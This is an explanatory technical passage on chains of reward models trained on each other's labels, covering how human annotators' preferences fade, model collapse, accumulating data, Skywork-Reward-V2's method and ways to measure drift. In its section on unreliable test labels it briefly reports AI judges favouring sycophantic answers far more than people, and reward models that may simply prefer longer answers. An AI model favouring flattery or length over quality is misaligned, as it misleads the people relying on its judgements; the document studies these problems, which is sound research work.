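| 0% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A 10% share of human labels makes almost no difference by R3, but in a long chain it preserves nearly half of the annotators' influence. If a long chain has already lost the annotators' preference and the developer adds 10% human labels only at the last link, that preference has a weight of only w × a, or 0.09. Adding the labels at every link gives it more weight because each teacher has also learned from people.

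Zhang and Chen (2026) prove a similar result for screening in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*. Screening ranks many variables by how closely they track the labels and discards the low-ranked ones. In their chain, each model labels data for the next. Without real labels, the original signal eventually vanishes, and in the worst case no method can pick the right variables from the labels better than chance. If a share *a* of the labels used for screening is real, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at *a* times its original size. The real labels don't train the earlier models, so this result corresponds to adding human labels only at the end of the chain.

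The share of human labels can be misleading, however. Suppose the prior counts as much as k labels, and each link has h human labels plus any number of machine labels. The formula then simplifies, and the annotators' long-run weight is

h / (h + k)

The number of machine labels does not affect the annotators' weight. If h and k are both 1,000, that weight is one half, whether the developer adds 9,000 machine labels or 9 million. More machine labels make the chain move more slowly, but they contain only what the previous model had already learned.

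As with machine labels, only human labels that test the preference count towards h.

Experiments on generative models also suggest that a small share of real data may not be enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) mixes fresh real data into every round of training. When the fresh share was 10%, errors still accumulated and the models' output became increasingly dispersed.

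### Keeping the original signal without new labels

The theorem that a chain ends at its learners' prior assumes that every learner sees the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, let the amount grow. They show that every learner in an endless chain will hold the original hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ε if learner t sees

m = (4 / d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

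examples. Here n is the number of possible hypotheses and p is the prior probability of the original one. The distance d measures how much its data differ from those of its closest rival, from 0 for identical data to 1 for no overlap.

The chance that a learner switches to a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the number of examples at link t grows with the logarithm of t, the sum of the chances of error stays small, even over infinitely many links.

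In the earlier example about citing sources, the annotators' view had a prior probability of 0.3 and each label was right 80% of the time, so d² is 0.36. For a 95% probability that every learner keeps the annotators' view, the formula requires 55 labels for the first learner, 80 for the tenth and 132 for the thousandth.

Preferences that vary in strength need more data. In Chazelle and Wang's Gaussian case, the amount of data must grow roughly in proportion to t, but the growth can be roughly logarithmic again if learners pick their teachers at random. If R10 and every model before it had chosen a random earlier model as teacher, R10 would on average be fewer than four links from the human labels, instead of ten. A developer could approximate this by keeping old reward models and using them as teachers.

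These results show how the signal can survive random error and the influence of the prior, but they don't address a teacher's consistent mistakes. More machine labels also can't recover anything in the human annotations that the first learner missed.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, put a limit on what a chain can learn. Each of their learners makes observations of its own, updates the belief it inherited, and passes the result on. If there are N equally likely hypotheses, the probability that the chain ends with the wrong one is at least

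1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

where I, in bits, is the smaller of two totals. One is the information that passes between learners. The other is what the first learner knew at the start plus what every observation added.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible sets of preferences, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits, and the original human labels supply 4 bits. A straight chain gets no further observations, so it ends with the wrong set at least 50% of the time, even if every link is perfect. New human labels that add 3 bits lower this minimum error rate to 20%.

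The links must also have enough capacity to carry the new information. In simulations where each learner made one observation, chains that could pass on less than about 7 bits per link ended up worse than their first learner. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, many improved for a while and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication. These thresholds depend on the task.

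Prystawski and colleagues' learners also pass on how much evidence supports a belief, but preference labels don't include this information. A soft label of 0.6 is the same whether it is based on ten human judgements or ten thousand, so R2 gets no information about how readily new human labels should override that label.

### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

In 2024, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compared chains that replace their data in each round with chains that keep all of it. For linear regression, if c is the error after the first round, the expected error after n rounds is

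Replacing: c × n

Accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each round's labels are added to the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times c, the error after one round. Each new round makes up a smaller part of the pooled data, so its noise matters less. After ten rounds the error is 1.55c, compared with 10c if each round's labels replace the earlier data.

The researchers also trained small language models on children's stories. Error on real data rose when each round's stories replaced the previous round's, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. With image models, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

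The proof assumes that each round's errors average zero. If every round instead added the same bias b, the formula behind the proof would give a total bias of

b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is 2.9b after ten rounds and 5.2b after 100, and has no upper limit. Replacement would give 10b and 100b. Accumulation therefore slows the growth of a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, but doesn't stop it.

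Later papers qualify the result further:

- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others collapse severely despite it.
- *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that synthetic data come to dominate the pool, so the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.
- *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

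*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some real data arrive in every round. Its simplest problem is estimating an average. If all the later data come from models, pooling everything eventually gives an estimate with 64% more variance than using the first round alone. If at least half the data in each round are real, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. If the real share, a, is less than half, the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/t²ᵃ. With 10% real data, ten times as many rounds would reduce the variance by about 37%, compared with 90% when at least half the data are real.

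Amin and colleagues also show how a rare mistake can become permanent. Suppose R1's training data contain no examples of a rare kind of pair, and R1 guesses the wrong winner. In later rounds, people label some of these pairs correctly, and the models repeat the mistake on the rest. Each new model follows the majority of all the labels so far. If people supply a fraction a of the labels, and a is less than half, the wrong labels may stay in the majority forever. A standard result on random walks puts the chance of this at 1 − 2a, or 80% when a is 10%.

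Other training methods avoid the problem as long as some labels come from people. One treats any label that contradicts the previous model as human, since only a person could have produced it. This works in theory, on the assumption that annotators never make mistakes. A developer can more simply record where each label came from and give the human ones more weight.

### Human examples that guide machine labels

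Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best-documented attempt to make a small number of human labels guide a much larger number of machine labels. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds of the following procedure:

1. They trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and used human-verified pairs to choose its best version.
2. They found the human-verified pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and searched a large pool for similar ones. If the model gave the correct winner a probability of 50% or less, they retrieved eight pairs. At 60% they retrieved four, and at 90% only one.
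3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs. Each prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled, and the researchers combined the models' verdicts.
4. They added the new machine labels to the training set and new human labels to the verified set.

They tested the parts of this method only in the first round because a complete comparison would have taken too long. Starting from a model trained on the initial data, they added more pairs and filtered them in different ways. Filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with machine labelling without those pairs.

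How much human labels helped depended on how the annotators worked. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw a language model's descriptions of each task and what a good answer needed, the score rose to 72.1. With the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants, it reached 74.2.

This is good evidence that human checking improves a reward model's skill. It is weaker evidence about values, because the benchmarks measure abilities such as finding correct answers, and the chain did not start with these annotators' preferences. Some of the benefit may also come from the tools. The annotators made the final decisions, but they followed guidelines that language models had helped write, so even these human labels contain some machine influence.

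### Other ways to anchor a chain

A limited budget for human labels may be well spent on difficult pairs. Liu and colleagues' search for a model's weak spots partly supports this, although it sent the pairs it found to language models. People find difficult pairs hard too, so each pair may need several annotators, and some will remain contested. In the Reddit project of Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons to 65% for the weakest on the hardest. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, compared with about 81% if the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent.

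Choosing pairs by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. If R1 strongly prefers wrong answers that sound certain, pairs containing them will never reach an annotator. As with CREAM, flagging the pairs on which two models disagree misses any bias they share. A developer should also send annotators a random sample of pairs, including ones on which the models agree.

Soft labels prevent the sharpening that hard labels cause, but they add no new information about what people want and they pass on the teacher's mistakes.

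The evidence for using several teachers is weak. Liu and colleagues combined several language models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias, but this alone brought a gain of only 0.1 points. Varying the base model doesn't restore the annotators' influence either, as the earlier example with Llama and Gemma showed.

Reusing the original human labels is cheap because the developer has already paid for them. Whenever Stiennon and colleagues trained a new reward model, they used every human label collected so far. In a chain with machine labels, adding the old human labels without giving them extra weight may have little effect. If 50,000 human labels are mixed with 950,000 machine labels, they make up 5% of the data, and each would need 19 times the weight of a machine label for the two groups to count equally. With weights that high, the student may memorise those particular pairs,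 including the annotators' mistakes.

Old human labels don't cover new topics or answers from newer models, so the developer has to collect more of them for those cases.

### Measuring drift at every link

To test whether these methods work, a developer needs human labels that were not used to train or select the models. The verified pairs that guided Skywork-Reward-V2 would be unsuitable, because the researchers chose models by their accuracy on those pairs and searched for training data similar to the pairs the models got wrong.

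Testing every model in the chain on the same pairs makes small changes in agreement with the human annotations easier to detect. Suppose R1 and R2 choose different winners on 10% of 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the change in agreement is then about 1 percentage point, compared with about 1.9 if each model had its own test pairs. With 4,000 shared pairs, the standard error falls to 0.5, so a loss of one point at a single link would be just about detectable.

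Overall agreement with the human labels can stay the same even as the reward models drift away from some annotators. Suppose three quarters of the test labels come from one group of annotators and a quarter from another. Between the first model in the chain and the last, agreement with the larger group rises from 80% to 84%, while agreement with the smaller group falls from 60% to 48%. Overall agreement is 75% for both models. The developer can see the change only by recording who made each label.

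*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) provides a test set that supports some of these comparisons. It contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena pairs judged by 6,120 people, sorted by topic and language. Results for the smaller groups are imprecise. At 60% agreement, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for the 568 German pairs, compared with 0.5 for the 8,842 English pairs.

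The researchers used nine reward models to train copies of the same Llama policy, and Arena users then compared the trained policies. A reward model's accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the users' preferences better than its accuracy on questions with known answers. Accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only nine models, but it supports checking each reward model in the chain on every category.

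A reward model's rate of agreement with people doesn't show why it picks the answers they prefer, and two models could score nearly the same for very different reasons. On the test set's harder prompts, ArmoRM agreed with people 60.6% of the time, while a baseline called the "naive verbosity model", which presumably just picks the longer answer, agreed 59.8% of the time. The original 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward agreed only 56.6% of the time.

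Direct probes of values can help separate these reasons. A developer could test every model on the same pairs that differ in one feature, contested survey questions, and lists of agency and communion words. Exhaustive token search would also find preferences that nobody thought to list. As with length, the developer should compare average probabilities as well as counts of winners.

The developer can also train R3's base model directly on the original human labels, as a control that shows what R3 would have learned without the intermediate links. If R3 and the control both favour communion words more than R1 does, and by the same amount, the base model is probably the cause. A difference between R3 and the control suggests that the relabelling had an effect, although R3's larger or different set of pairs could also contribute.

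### When the test labels are unreliable

All these measurements depend on the test labels. Frick and colleagues warn that labels written by a language model introduce bias even when people check them. The preference leakage described earlier increases this risk if the labelling model is related to a teacher in the chain. A test set built from Skywork pairs, for example, would partly measure agreement with ArmoRM.

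Using more judges doesn't necessarily solve this. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested all chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. Any two judges that choose the sycophantic answer 80% of the time must agree on at least 60% of pairs, and a developer could mistake that agreement for evidence that the judges are right. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that having models evaluate models adds uncertainty unless human judgements or the results of real tasks anchor the evaluation.

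Labels recorded as human can have the same problem, because annotators who rely on AI assistants may sometimes repeat a model's output. If half the labels at each link are nominally human but 40% of those repeat the previous reward model's label, the true human share is 30%, and the annotators' long-run weight in the earlier formula falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

People's standards can also change. Stiennon and colleagues call this "labeler drift" and say it can happen as new labellers join and existing ones gain experience. To check for it, they had labellers compare an early model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. The share of labellers who preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant.

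This check covers only one kind of comparison, so it could miss a change in how labellers judge politeness or political balance. It also needs many labels. With 500 choices per batch, a rise from 60% to 66% in the share favouring the early model is barely distinguishable from chance.

The problem is harder when a chain lasts for years. Frick and colleagues can keep their test up to date by collecting new Arena votes, but the voters and the answers then change at the same time. A developer could separate the two changes by having current annotators relabel some of the original pairs in each batch and scoring every reward model against both the old and new labels. If R3 matches the old labels as often as R1 did, but matches the new labels less often than the old ones, the annotators' standards have probably changed, and the developer must decide which labels the chain should follow.
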